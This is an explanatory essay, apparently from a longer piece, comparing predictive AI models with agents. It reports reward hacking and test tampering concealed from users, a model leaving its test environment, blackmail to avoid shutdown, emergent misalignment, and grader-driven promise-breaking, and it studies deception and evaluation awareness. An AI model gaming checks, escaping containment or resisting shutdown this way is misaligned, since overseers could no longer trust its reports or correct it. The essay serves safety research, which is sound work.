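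Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that developers may get agents without deciding to build them. Their *Aren’t AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that AI systems tend to become more "driven" as training makes them more effective. Hard problems take persistence, so training rewards systems that find a way around obstacles instead of giving up, and it strengthens whatever produced the workaround. They expect this tendency to grow as developers train systems on longer and harder problems.

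Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model that Anthropic released in 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks that came with tests. It wrote code that just returned the values the tests expected, or it changed the tests. Anthropic reported this, and users said the model sometimes hid what it had done. Nobody had asked it to cheat, but cheating had presumably succeeded in training. OpenAI's o1 found that one of its tests was broken, and got out of its test environment to fix it.

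These cases are good evidence that rewarding results can produce behaviour developers didn't intend. But the models had already been through reinforcement learning, so they are weaker evidence about a model trained only to predict. Yudkowsky and Soares also give a simpler reason to expect agents: the companies are trying to build them because users and investors want them.

### From predictor to agent in four steps

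Building an agent around a good predictor takes very little extra work. Suppose that a shop owner has a predictor and wants as much profit as possible next week. A good week brings in $1,000 and a bad one $200. A short program could run the following loop:

1. Propose some actions. The program can ask the predictor what shop owners in this position usually try.
2. Predict the results. For each action, it asks how likely a good week would be if the shop took that action.
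3. Score the results. It multiplies the probability of each result by its value and adds them up.
4. Act. It carries out the action with the highest score, records what happened, and starts again.

In symbols, the program picks the action *a* that makes this sum as large as possible, where *o* stands for a possible outcome and V for its value to the owner:

score of *a* = sum over all *o* of P(*o* | *a*) × V(*o*)

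| Possible action | Predicted chance of a good week | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|
| Change nothing | 0.40 | $520 |
| Cut prices | 0.55 | $640 |
| Email every customer | 0.70 | $760 |

The program sends the emails. If it printed the table instead, it would be Karnofsky's tool, and the two versions may differ by a single line of code. Both use the same predictor, which was never rewarded for profit in training and whose forecasts may be completely honest, but the version that sends the emails chooses actions for their effects.

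Removing the person also removes their chance to consider things the score leaves out. The owner might have looked at the table and remembered that customers hate these emails and that some would never come back. The program accounts for that loss only if someone has included it in V. It also tends to pick actions whose forecasts are too optimistic, because overestimating an action's value moves it up the table. A predictor with small errors can therefore make a worse agent than its average accuracy suggests.

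Many language-model agents, such as AutoGPT, don't calculate scores. The scaffold runs whatever command the model writes, so the model's prediction of an action becomes the action. LawZero's planned agent would calculate scores and apply its guardrail before the last step.

Hudson still thinks predictors are among the best hopes for safety, but concedes that they are easy to turn into agents. In his account, this only takes scaffolding that generates actions and evaluates their outcomes, so superhuman predictors and superhuman general agents will by default arrive together. An agent that chooses actions by their consequences must also predict those consequences, so it must contain a predictor, which developers might be able to extract. Hudson takes this as a reason to study predictors whatever developers end up building. But since there is almost no technical barrier to turning a predictor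 into an agent, only developers' own choices or rules could keep the world from going beyond predictors.

### How much of the work prediction does

Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, partly defends prediction. He accepts that people will build agents and find them useful, and he doesn't claim that tools alone could bring the same economic benefits. But he argues that training a very large model to predict a fixed body of data is an extremely efficient way to turn computing power into ability. He compares the resulting model to a forklift that does the heavy lifting, with a light adapter added to make it a chatbot or an agent. He estimated that 99.9% of the computing power for GPT-3.5 went into the predictor.

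On this view, agents and predictors specialise more than they compete, which was a reasonable description of systems at the time. In a 2023 discussion, *Can we evaluate the tool versus agent AGI prediction*, one participant judged both sides of the 2012 dispute "fairly wrong" because AI had turned out more general than advocates of tools expected, but was hardly agentic. They still thought agents would probably come.

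Bengio, Clare and colleagues reported a shift toward training after pretraining, which makes the word "light" look doubtful. A training stage's share of computing power is also a poor guide to how much it adds to a model's ability. Where pretraining used 99.9% of the computing power, a developer could increase the later training a hundredfold and pretraining would still account for about 91% of the total, even if the later training had made the difference between a model that describes how to fix a program and one that fixes it. Self-play similarly took AlphaGo beyond the level of the games it had learned to predict.

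A weaker version of Barak's claim still holds, because developers apply reinforcement learning to a pretrained predictor, and it would work badly without one. Gwern agrees on this point, calling reinforcement learning "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch" but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. If both are right, the developer of an agent starts with everything the developer of a predictor has and then adds to it. Barak's argument therefore explains why agents contain strong predictors, but it gives little reason to think that predictors will remain competitive with agents.

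### A growth model of tools and agents

In *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, Tobias Sytsma (2025) of RAND, an American policy research organisation, tries to estimate what an economy would give up by staying with AI tools. He compares two imaginary versions of the period from 2025 to 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people work and do research but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI systems can do people's work, including research, without supervision and can copy themselves. He presents these as extremes that mark out the range of possibilities, not as forecasts.

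Both worlds use a standard equation in which output depends on physical capital K, the level of technology A, and labour:

Tool World: output = K^0.35 × (A × people)^0.65

Agent World: output = K^0.35 × (A × (people + ω × agents))^0.65

Sytsma lets ω, the number of human workers that one agent can match, vary between 1 and 10. If there were as many agents as workers and ω were 1, labour would double and output would rise by about 57%, even without better technology or more capital. Companies get more agents by buying computing hardware, which becomes 15% cheaper every year until its price reaches a floor. From some date between 2026 and 2030, the number of agents can also grow faster than the amount of hardware.

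Technology improves through research, but new ideas become harder to find as knowledge accumulates. In Tool World, the only remedy is more human researchers or better tools for them. In Agent World, the agents can do research too, so the research workforce can grow far beyond the human population.

Many of these quantities are unknown. Sytsma therefore ran 1,000 simulations with different combinations of values, and obtained these results:

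| | No AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median annual growth | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
| Average output in 2045, no AI = 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 3.68 |
| Average output in 2045, Tool World = 1 | | 1.00 | 3.55 |

Agents add an average of 3.8 percentage points to annual growth, with a median of 2.6. In different places, the publication describes the resulting economy as "three times", "nearly four times" and 3.6 times larger than Tool World's, and the table supports 3.6.

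A minority of runs with explosive growth raise that average a lot. In some of them, Agent World's output ends up several orders of magnitude larger than Tool World's. An economy that grows at the median rate of 4.6% for 20 years ends up only about 1.65 times as large as one that grows at 2.0%, which is still an enormous gain but far below 3.6. In about 2% of the runs, Tool World grows faster, by around 0.1 percentage points a year, because the agents are inefficient and there is too little computing power to run many of them.

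The result depends most on how many agents a given amount of hardware can support, followed by how much the economy invests in hardware and how good the agents are at research. When agents make up less than a quarter of the research workforce, growth is only slightly faster than in Tool World. The large gains come when agents make up more than 90% of the workforce, and even then mostly in the 2040s.

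Sytsma acknowledges that the model favours agents by design. He assumes that the problems of safety and control are solved, that the agents work for human ends, and that displaced workers cause no disruption. In the model, AI agents can take over any human job and are never less productive than an average worker, although he notes that existing systems may be. Tool World's slow growth also follows from the model's design, which defines it as limited by the size of the human population.

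More important for predictors, the model assumes that tools make a human researcher between 1.1 and 1.9 times as productive, so no tool can double a researcher's output. It also assumes that tools help ordinary production only through the new ideas researchers find. A predictor of the kind Hubinger and colleagues describe, which could write out years of human research on request, would exceed that productivity range immediately, as would Drexler's services, which automate research one task at a time. The model gives a rough value for removing people as the limit on growth, but it can't show whether strong predictors would remove much of that limit without becoming agents.

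Even with these advantages for agents, Sytsma finds the economic cost of caution fairly modest. He estimates that the unmodelled benefits of Tool World, such as greater safety, would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the annual output of 2025 to make up for the output lost through 2045. The lower figure is for a planner who strongly dislikes risk. Suppose that losing control of AI would do damage equivalent to 100 years of output. On a simple calculation of expected losses, agents would then not be worth using if they raised the chance of that disaster by more than 2.8 percentage points. The cost of caution would be higher over a longer period, because the gap between the two economies keeps widening. If the gap in growth continued indefinitely, his range would rise to between 2.4 and 7.7 years of output.

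A company deciding whether to use agents doesn't make that calculation, since it would collect much of the gain and bear only a small part of the risk. Sytsma estimates that getting agents that can replicate themselves one year sooner is worth about 60% of a year's output, which indicates the size of the incentive to hurry.

### Agents in companies in 2026

Large companies are adopting agents quickly, but the share of organisations that report an effect of AI on earnings has not grown. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (2026) reports that 40% of companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue have moved beyond trials and are scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share of organisations that attribute any effect on earnings to AI was 37%. PPC Land's *Most companies still pilot AI programs despite widespread adoption* reports that this share was 39% in the previous survey,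 and that most of those organisations put the effect at less than 5% of earnings.

The earnings question covers all kinds of AI, not only agents, and the answers are the respondents' own estimates. Still, if agents already gave companies a large advantage, we would expect the share to have risen. Eight in ten respondents do say that AI has made them more productive. Those gains may be going into better work or shorter hours, or the cost of running the systems may be offsetting them. FM magazine's *Companies’ financial value from AI holds firm in 2026* (2026) reports that operating costs are limiting the use of AI at several companies, though most plan to invest more.

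Companies have also replaced workers more slowly than they expected. The share of respondents who predicted in 2025 that AI would reduce their workforce was about twice the share who reported a reduction a year later. This looks more like Tool World than Agent World. But Sytsma's model also predicts very little extra growth while agents do only a small part of the work, so flat earnings in 2026 don't show whether large gains will come later. Companies are scaling agents before most can show a profit, so the spread of agents better supports Gwern's claim about what people will choose than the claim that agents perform better.

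Adoption is still low when measured by type of work. IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype* gives figures for companies of all sizes from the survey, which drew 1,719 responses from 97 countries in May and June 2026. Only 12% were scaling agents in IT, 11% in knowledge management and 10% in software engineering. In these jobs, an agent can do much of the work by reading and writing files, and can often check the result itself. The figure was 3% in manufacturing, which requires moving physical objects.

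## Using a weaker model fully or a stronger one only for prediction

If a model can do more work as an agent than as a predictor, people who use models only for prediction need a stronger one to do the same work. That could make prediction, the cautious choice, more dangerous than using a weaker model as an agent. A commenter raised this objection in 2024 under *The Case for Predictive Models*, Hudson's post arguing that the 2023 proposal deserved more attention.

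### The 2024 exchange

The commenter compared careful prediction with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards a model for answers that people rate highly. They thought this training would get more out of a model than prediction under carefully chosen conditions would, so prediction would need a larger model to be equally useful. They considered that much riskier than fully eliciting what a smaller model can do. Developers would also have to coordinate to wait, but the commenter thought the plan would make things worse even if they managed it.

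Hudson replied that this was the heart of their disagreement. Hudson mostly accepted the criticisms of the method for existing language models and agreed that bigger models are much riskier, but expected that "we're going to get them anyway". Bigger models would bring new problems, such as forecasts of faked observations and forecasts that change their own outcome. Training on human feedback would also become riskier, because a more capable model is more likely to be deceptively aligned. Hudson wanted researchers to prepare for the dangers of strong predictors, whatever people ended up using them for.

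The commenter then gave an example in which "GPT-6", used to its full ability, could make safety research ten times as fast. Developers who insisted on careful prediction would have to leave that ability unused until "GPT-8", used only for prediction, was equally useful, and GPT-8 would be much riskier because it would be much smarter. In 2024 these were names for imaginary future models, not for products OpenAI has released since. The exchange ended without Hudson saying what to do with GPT-6 in the meantime.

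### What waiting costs

Some invented numbers show how demanding the objection is. Suppose that capability doubles with each generation, and that full use provides all of a model's capability while prediction provides a quarter of it. Suppose also that restricting a model to prediction multiplies its risk, meaning the chance that using it leads to a catastrophe, by *k*. If *k* is 0.5, prediction is half as risky as full use of the same model.

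| Generation | Useful work, full use | Useful work, prediction only | Risk, full use | Risk, prediction only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 2.5 | 2% | 2*k*% |
| 2 | 20 | 5 | 5% | 5*k*% |
| 3 | 40 | 10 | 12% | 12*k*% |

If the job requires 10 units of useful work, generation 1 can do it at a risk of 2% when used fully. A model used only for prediction can't do it until generation 3, at a risk of 12*k*%. Waiting for generation 3 is safer only if *k* is below 1/6, which means that restricting the model to prediction must remove more than five-sixths of its risk. Halving the risk would still leave 6%, three times the risk of using generation 1 fully.

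Other developers' models add to the risk of waiting. We should count only the risk that earlier safety research would have prevented, since the rest exists either way. If that preventable risk is one percentage point, *k* has to be below about 1/12 for the predictor to be the better choice. If it is two points, even a perfectly safe predictor would at best equal the alternative.

The result also depends on the share of capability that prediction delivers. If it delivered half, generation 2 would be enough and *k* would only have to be below 0.4. But even a small shortfall can delay users by a whole generation. At 90%, generation 1 would deliver only 9 of the 10 units required, so they would have to wait for generation 2.

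### If stronger models come anyway

Hudson's reply changes the comparison. If generation 3 will exist and somebody will use it, the choice is between using it fully, at a risk of 12%, and using it only for prediction, at a risk of 12*k*%. Prediction is then the better choice whenever *k* is below 1, provided that 10 units of useful work are enough. A restriction that halves the risk, which was far from sufficient in the earlier comparison, is now worthwhile because it lowers the risk from 12% to 6%.

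So the two sides may disagree about whether successors will be built regardless, as well as about *k* and the share of capability that prediction delivers. We can treat the first of these as a probability, *b*. Suppose a cautious developer can either use generation 1 fully and stop there, or build generation 3 and use it only for prediction. If the developer stops, there is a probability *b* that somebody else builds generation 3 and uses it fully. Ignoring the small chance of two catastrophes, stopping carries a risk of 2% plus 12*b*%, so prediction is safer if:

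12*k* < 2 + 12*b*, or *k* < 1/6 + *b*

| Probability that others build and fully use generation 3 | Prediction is safer if *k* is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 |
| 0.25 | 0.42 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.83 or more | 1 |

The top row is the commenter's case and the bottom row is Hudson's. How likely developers and states are to hold back is a separate question, but even a moderate chance that they won't makes the requirement on *k* much easier to meet.

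However, the formula assumes that the cautious developer's predictor replaces the fully used model. If a rival builds a generation 3 model and uses it fully anyway, the risk of 12*b*% appears on both sides and cancels out, and *k* must again be below 1/6. The predictor's research might make the rival's model safer, but research done with generation 1 might do the same, and sooner. The argument that stronger models will come anyway therefore supports prediction only if the people who control those models can be persuaded to use them that way, a condition that *The Case for Predictive Models* accepts.

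A developer could also do both, using generation 1 fully now and restricting generation 3 to prediction later. Suppose everyone expects generation 3 to arrive and to be used fully, at a risk of 12%. Using generation 1 first adds its own 2%, so the early research has to reduce the later risk by about 15% to pay for itself:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.85 × 0.12 ≈ 0.12

If generation 3 will be used only for prediction, with *k* at 0.5, there is less risk to remove, and the early research has to reduce it by about a third. Research at ten times the normal speed could plausibly achieve either reduction, provided the results arrive in time and developers adopt them. The inevitability of stronger models is therefore a poor reason to leave a useful weaker model unused, though it is a good reason to study how to use the stronger ones safely.

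### How much prediction delivers

The commenter expected prediction to deliver only a small share of a model's capability, for several reasons. The method's advantage is supposed to be that users know what they have asked the model to predict. A user who tried a thousand prompts and kept the one whose answers looked best might do very well, but nobody would know what condition that prompt had set up, and the user would have selected outputs for their results, much as reinforcement learning does. To keep the advantage, users have to stay with prompts they understand. The commenter doubted that these could compete with further training, and thought it hard to know what condition even a simple prompt sets up.

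They also objected that a capable model probably has to understand, to some extent, that it is an AI. A model that recognises this might stop predicting what an expert would write and instead write at the level of GPT-3.5, presumably because much of the AI-written text it has seen came from weak models. Still, they thought it plausible that models behave somewhat like predictors even after reinforcement learning, and that developers might adjust training to take advantage of this, but they didn't consider it a complete plan for safety.

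Some of these difficulties apply only to predictions about unlikely or imaginary worlds. *The Case for Predictive Models* concedes that a model may need extra training to make such predictions, but points out that other uses, such as forecasting the results of people's plans, don't require them.

More modest requests lower the share, because the model is less likely to predict text written by a malign AI, but they also lower *k*, because they yield less useful work. Suppose cautious requests cut *k* from 0.2 to 0.1 and the share from a quarter to an eighth. The job would then require generation 4, and if risk keeps growing at the same rate, full use of that model would carry a risk of about 29%. Using it only for prediction would carry a risk of 2.9%, compared with 2.4% for less cautious requests to generation 3, so the extra caution would make the plan riskier overall.

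Assuming a constant share may overstate the value of prediction. If people still have to do a fifth of the original work themselves, such as running experiments, Amdahl's law limits the speed-up to five times. Waiting for a stronger model would then never produce the tenfold speed-up in the example. Predicting the experiments' results would remove this limit only if the predictions were reliable enough for people to skip the experiments.

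### Risk from capability and risk from use

In the commenter's example, GPT-8 is riskier because it is smarter. If risk depended only on a model's capability, *k* would be 1, and waiting for a stronger predictor would always be a mistake. If it depended only on how people train and use the model, *k* could be close to zero. Neither extreme is plausible, because the total risk includes several dangers, and restricting a model's use reduces some more than others.

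If Hubinger and colleagues are right that prediction is an easier goal to train, restricting a model to prediction helps most with the danger that training gives it long-term goals of its own. The restriction also prevents the damage an agent can do by acting before anyone checks its plan. Neither benefit is certain, but both are reasons to expect *k* to be below 1.

Using a model only for prediction does not make it less dangerous if it is stolen. The stolen copy is as capable as the original, and the thief can add the short program that turns a predictor into an agent. The owner's staff could do the same. Suppose that 3 of generation 3's 12 percentage points come from dangers like these. Even if the restriction removed every other danger, *k* would be 0.25, above the limit of 1/6, so the developer would also have to protect the model much better.

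Prediction also brings its own risk, because a model that accurately predicts brilliant research may be predicting what a malign AI would write. If restricting generation 3 to prediction removed nine-tenths of its ordinary risk, a risk of 1.2% would remain. If imitating a malign AI added 1 percentage point, the total would be about 2.2%, slightly more than the risk of using generation 1 fully.

For these reasons, *k* is probably well below 1 for a carefully run project, but there is little reason to expect it to be below 1/6. The commenter's argument requires only that a few dangers grow with capability and remain when use is restricted, even if risk doesn't follow capability exactly.

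### Pushing a weaker model to its limit

The example also assumes that the weaker model keeps its lower risk when developers get everything they can out of it. Better prompts and more attempts leave the model itself unchanged, but reinforcement learning alters what it tends to do. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's cheating on programming tests shows that this can introduce bad behaviour along with useful skills. The 2% figure therefore has to be the model's risk after elicitation. If full elicitation raised generation 1's risk to 4%, *k* would only have to be below 1/3 for waiting to be safer. With a predictor that halves the risk, generation 1's risk would have to triple to 6% for waiting to be equally safe.

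A weaker model's work may remain easier to inspect even when the model is fully elicited. If it reaches a result through written steps, tools and repeated attempts, people can inspect much of the work. A stronger predictor may do more of the same reasoning inside its network, where nobody can read it. The weaker model's written steps are useful for inspection only if they reflect how it actually reached its answer.

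It is also unclear how much unused ability models have. In a comment under *We are likely in an AI overhang and this is bad*, one participant guessed that the gap between what models can do and what people get from them had shrunk or stayed the same since GPT-4. They reasoned that reinforcement learning had already drawn out much of the easily accessible ability, at least on the kinds of tasks used in training. They allowed that models might still underperform on messier work whose results are hard to check. As a rough upper limit, they suggested assuming that better elicitation could make a model as good at that work as at the tasks it was trained on.

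If this informed guess is right, a fully elicited GPT-6 would be close to the product a company would have released anyway, and its risks would be relatively familiar. Prediction-only use would then require developers to give up training they already rely on. Safety research is partly the messy kind of work, so developers might still get more of it from an existing model. Gains on a single task can be large, as they were for GLM-4.5-Air in forecasting.

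The figure of 2% may leave out a further risk of speeding up research. A model that makes safety research ten times as fast could probably also help build its successors. *The Case for Predictive Models* raises this concern about predictors, whose owners could use them to advance AI capabilities, but the concern applies at least as much to a weaker model used fully. A developer who used generation 1 fully could bring generation 3 closer and lose some of the time that the safety research was meant to gain.

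### Whether usefulness has a threshold

In the example, a model is worth waiting for only once it makes safety research ten times as fast. With that threshold, prediction with generations 1 and 2 is worth nothing, and the whole benefit has to come from generation 3. Such a threshold would be realistic if researchers had to solve a hard problem by a fixed date and a partial solution was no use.

If partial progress is valuable, there may be no need to wait for a successor model. In the invented numbers, using generation 1 only for prediction delivers 2.5 units of useful work at a risk of 2*k*%, or 0.8*k* percentage points per unit. Full use of the same model carries a risk of 0.2 points per unit. Prediction is therefore less risky per unit of work if *k* is below 1/4, the share of the model's capability that it delivers. This is still demanding, but easier to meet than a threshold of 1/6.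 Someone who could accept slower research might reasonably choose to use generation 1 only for prediction.

Different uses also require different levels of capability. *The Case for Predictive Models* notes that a model used to forecast the results of people's plans only has to forecast better than people do, and doesn't need to predict future scientific discoveries. It suggests using such forecasts to assess laws, company policies or ways of persuading others to cooperate that might gain time even if they didn't permanently reduce the danger. AI forecasters may soon be better than people at predicting the results of short-term plans, if they improve on conditional questions.

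For these uses, developers would not have to leave a transformative model unused while they waited for a riskier one. The objection is much stronger against using predictors to replace years of human research, because an agent built on a weaker model might do that research first.

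## Whether a model trained to predict remains only a predictor

How much risk a developer removes by using a strong model only for prediction depends on whether training has given the model goals of its own. A model that only predicts has no goals for its answers to serve, but one with goals could pursue them through its predictions. Limiting people to reading those predictions would then be a much weaker safeguard.

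Hubinger and colleagues list nine things a pretrained language model might be. They range from a table of how often words follow one another to a deceptive agent seeking power. These would behave differently from one another on material unlike the training text, so knowing only that a model was trained to predict is not enough to rely on it safely.

### Three hypotheses

Most recent evidence bears on three of these possibilities. One is that the model is a predictor of text, which infers the kind of document from the text so far and continues it accordingly. In that case, any goals in its output belong to the people or characters it is predicting.

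A model trained to predict may be a predictor that later training has steered toward one character. *The Persona Selection Model*, by Anthropic researchers Marks, Lindsey and Olah (February 2026), argues that pretraining teaches a model to predict many characters, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the helpful Assistant that users talk to.

The model may instead be an agent with its own aims, which plays the Assistant only while doing so serves them. Researchers often picture this agent as a shoggoth, a fictional monster, wearing a friendly mask.

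| Hypothesis | Behaviour outside the training data | Where its goals appear |
|---|---|---|
| Predictor of text | Continues as the likeliest author would | They change with the document |
| Predictor steered toward one character | Acts as that character would | Wherever the character appears |
| Agent with its own aims | Pursues the same aims in new settings | Everywhere, even with no character present |

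Marks and colleagues also describe a case between the last two, in which later training adds a simple mechanism for switching characters. Suppose a model can predict two characters, Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics. It could learn to predict Alice telling a lie, or to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. In the second case, the system withholds what it knows although neither character is lying, so someone who examined only the characters would miss the withholding.

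Finished models still behave like text predictors in some settings. When Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 a request for a poem about cats without the formatting that marks a conversation, it treated the request as a fragment of a programmer's notebook file and completed the file instead of writing a poem.

Another of their tests gave a different result. They wrote a message in which a person tosses a coin to decide which of two tasks to give the model, and had the model predict how the coin landed. In one version, heads meant an easy probability problem and tails meant planning to poison a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 put the probability of heads at 88% and tails at 1%. Across 50 versions, it consistently favoured the outcome that led to the task it preferred. The pretrained model Anthropic made it from usually stayed near 50%.

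This is a bad prediction for a fair coin. Counting only heads and tails, the model gave heads a probability of about 99%, which has an expected logarithmic loss of 2.25, compared with 0.69 for a prediction of 50%. So Claude Sonnet 4.5 is no longer purely a predictor of text. The preference could belong to an underlying agent, or the Assistant's traits could be showing up in text that the Assistant isn't supposed to be writing. The model might also have learned to predict worlds in which things go the way the Assistant would like. Marks and colleagues consider the evidence inconclusive.

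The pretrained model's 50% is only partly reassuring. The researchers chose the tasks according to the finished model's preferences, so the test would not have detected different aims in the pretrained model. The test also doesn't show which part of the later training caused the difference, since that training normally includes both imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning.

### Pretraining on text about AI

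Few experiments seem to have studied deception in models before any reinforcement learning. The closest evidence comes from researchers who changed the text about AI given to a model and then checked how it predicted an AI would behave.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. One learned from ordinary web text. Another learned from text filtered to remove most discussion of AI, which meant replacing about 9% of the documents. The other two learned from ordinary text plus about 1% invented documents about AI systems facing high-stakes choices. The AI systems behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

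The researchers then told each model that it was an AI assistant and gave it thousands of situations, each with two possible actions. The bad action always had some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources. The invented documents covered the situations in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

| Text used in pretraining | Bad action chosen, first set | Bad action chosen, second set |
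|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Training text about AI therefore affects how a model predicts an AI will act. The figures are weaker evidence that ordinary text makes models malicious. With two options, guessing would produce the bad action half the time, so 45% and 51% could come from a model that had learned little about how an AI assistant would act. The good examples had the clearest effect, which carried over to situations the documents didn't cover.

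The effect also persisted after some further training. Tice and colleagues trained all four models on good conversations and on pairs of better and worse answers. When instructed to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model trained on text about well-behaved AI still chose the bad action 9% of the time, against 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra text about bad AI now chose the bad action less often than the ordinary one. Tice and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning on difficult tasks, and they caution that their models are far smaller than the leading ones and that answers to multiple-choice questions are weak evidence of what an agent would do.

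Anthropic looked for the same effect in much larger models after finding that Claude 4 models sometimes resorted to blackmail in a fictional test, in which the model reads company emails and learns that an engineer who is about to shut it down is having an affair. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered whether Anthropic's training had accidentally rewarded such behavior. They concluded that it happened mainly because the training had covered ordinary conversations but hardly any situations with tools, so in those situations the model fell back on what pretraining had taught it to expect of an AI in a dramatic story.

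In a related test, in which the AI could sabotage research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude, so its conduct depended on which character it was predicting. In another experiment, models' rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19% after further training on documents about the values Anthropic wants Claude to have and on stories about admirable AI systems, although the stories weren't about blackmail. This comparison appears to have been made before any reinforcement learning, so it is some of the best evidence that a model can act on goals it has picked up from text.

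Anthropic's public account went further and blamed fiction found online, as Leistner (2026) reported for Euronews in *Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts*. Kutasov and colleagues showed that adding good stories helps, but they did not train a model without the bad ones. Tice and colleagues came closer, but their filter removed research papers and news along with the fiction.

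These experiments all concern text about AI. Bengio's worry is broader, because people pursue goals in almost everything they write, and filtering out such writing would remove most of the training data.

### Narrow training that changes conduct broadly

Jan Betley and colleagues found in 2025 that a small amount of bad training can affect a model's behaviour far outside the subject of that training. They trained models further on examples of an assistant answering programming requests with insecure code. The models then gave hostile or harmful answers to ordinary questions unrelated to code, an effect known as emergent misalignment. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), a follow-up study, reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It did not appear when the training code was secure, or when the examples presented the insecure code as educational. According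 to Longterm Wiki, a secondary source, the training used 6,000 examples, and the rate of misaligned answers was about 20% for GPT-4o and 50% for the newer GPT-4.1.

The character hypothesis explains this well. Each training example is evidence about what sort of assistant would write it. Suppose a model starts out 99% sure that the assistant is honest and 1% sure that it is malicious, and that an honest assistant writes insecure code 2% of the time and a malicious one 80% of the time. After one insecure answer:

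P(malicious | insecure code) = 0.01 × 0.8 / (0.01 × 0.8 + 0.99 × 0.02) ≈ 0.29

After two such answers, the probability is about 94%. If the user had asked for insecure code, both assistants would have written it and the probability would have stayed at 1%. This matches the harmless result with educational code. Marks and colleagues also cite experiments in which models did not become broadly misaligned when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code.

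Some evidence also comes from inside the models. Researchers who studied emergent misalignment in GPT-4o found a pattern of internal activity that they could adjust to increase or reduce the bad behaviour. The same pattern was active when the model read quotations from morally dubious characters, so the further training seems to have brought out a character the model had already learned to predict.

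Good conduct can spread in the same way. Kutasov and colleagues first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI declining to misbehave in situations much like their tests. This cut misconduct only from 22% to 15%. Training on a far smaller set of conversations, in which the AI gives a user thoughtful advice about an ethical dilemma, reduced it to about 1%. The model learned more about the character from examples that explained the reasons for good conduct.

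Later training may hide a bad character without removing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes an experiment that trained GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 first on insecure code and then on examples of helpful and harmless answers. After 10,000 such examples, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to only 0.1% of the standard questions. But some misconduct returned, at a low rate, when the questions resembled the insecure-code training data.

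Emergent misalignment suggests that predictive training is not safe in itself. Betley and colleagues trained models to match recorded text, as pretraining does, rather than rewarding them for results, and the models still became broadly misaligned. The models had already learned to act as assistants, so this doesn't show what would happen to a pure predictor. But it does mean that the choice of text matters as well as the training objective. LawZero's plan to record each claim as something a particular person said is meant to address this problem, though nobody has tested whether it would prevent emergent misalignment.

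### Changes during reinforcement learning

The best-known measurement of what reinforcement learning adds came in September 2025 from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception. During an experimental run of reinforcement learning aimed only at making a model more capable, the share of tests in which the model wrote in its reasoning that it might be in a test rose from 2% to 20.6%. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives the same final figure but links a starting level of 1–2% to Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It also reports that covert misconduct became more common when researchers suppressed this awareness and less common when they increased it, so ordinary tests may make a model look better behaved than it is.

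*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) studies a wider habit called metagaming, in which a model reasons about how someone will grade or supervise its work. According to OpenAI, metagaming became more common during capabilities training in o3, a model it released in 2025, and in newer models. The increase appeared in safety tests, ability tests and games. A passage quoted in a discussion of *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* confirms that the o3 run came before any safety training, so safety training cannot have caused the rise.

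A model that recognises a test does not necessarily have aims of its own, because a very good text predictor should also be able to tell a test from a real request. In the discussion of *Models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade*, the metagaming researchers reply to a critic that they had described metagaming as harmless in itself, and that successful cheating remained very rare over the period they studied.

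Newer figures don't form a simple upward trend. Forkast reports that Apollo found written awareness of safety tests in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July 2026, and in 43% from an earlier version of GPT-5.5 saved during training. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate in its own tests of leading models. The rate depends heavily on the tests, and none of these figures include awareness that a model doesn't write down.

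Apollo and OpenAI later ran an experiment that avoids this last problem by measuring what a model does. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints from the o3 run and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents stating that the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and the other on invented documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a programming task that they could finish only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

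| Checkpoint | Promise broken, model told that the grader rewards finishing | Promise broken, model told that the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

By the end of training, whether the model kept its promise depended largely on what it had learned about the grader. In 14 programming tests about style, late checkpoints also tended to follow the grader's supposed preferences more than early ones did. When the documents set users against OpenAI's leadership and didn't mention the grader, the results changed comparatively little during training. Training therefore seems to have made the model more responsive to graders in particular.

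The experiment compares early and late reinforcement learning, so it doesn't show how the pretrained model would have behaved. It also covers only one run, which didn't include the safety training that OpenAI gives its products. But it is better evidence than the figures on test awareness, because the researchers changed one belief and saw the behaviour change with it.

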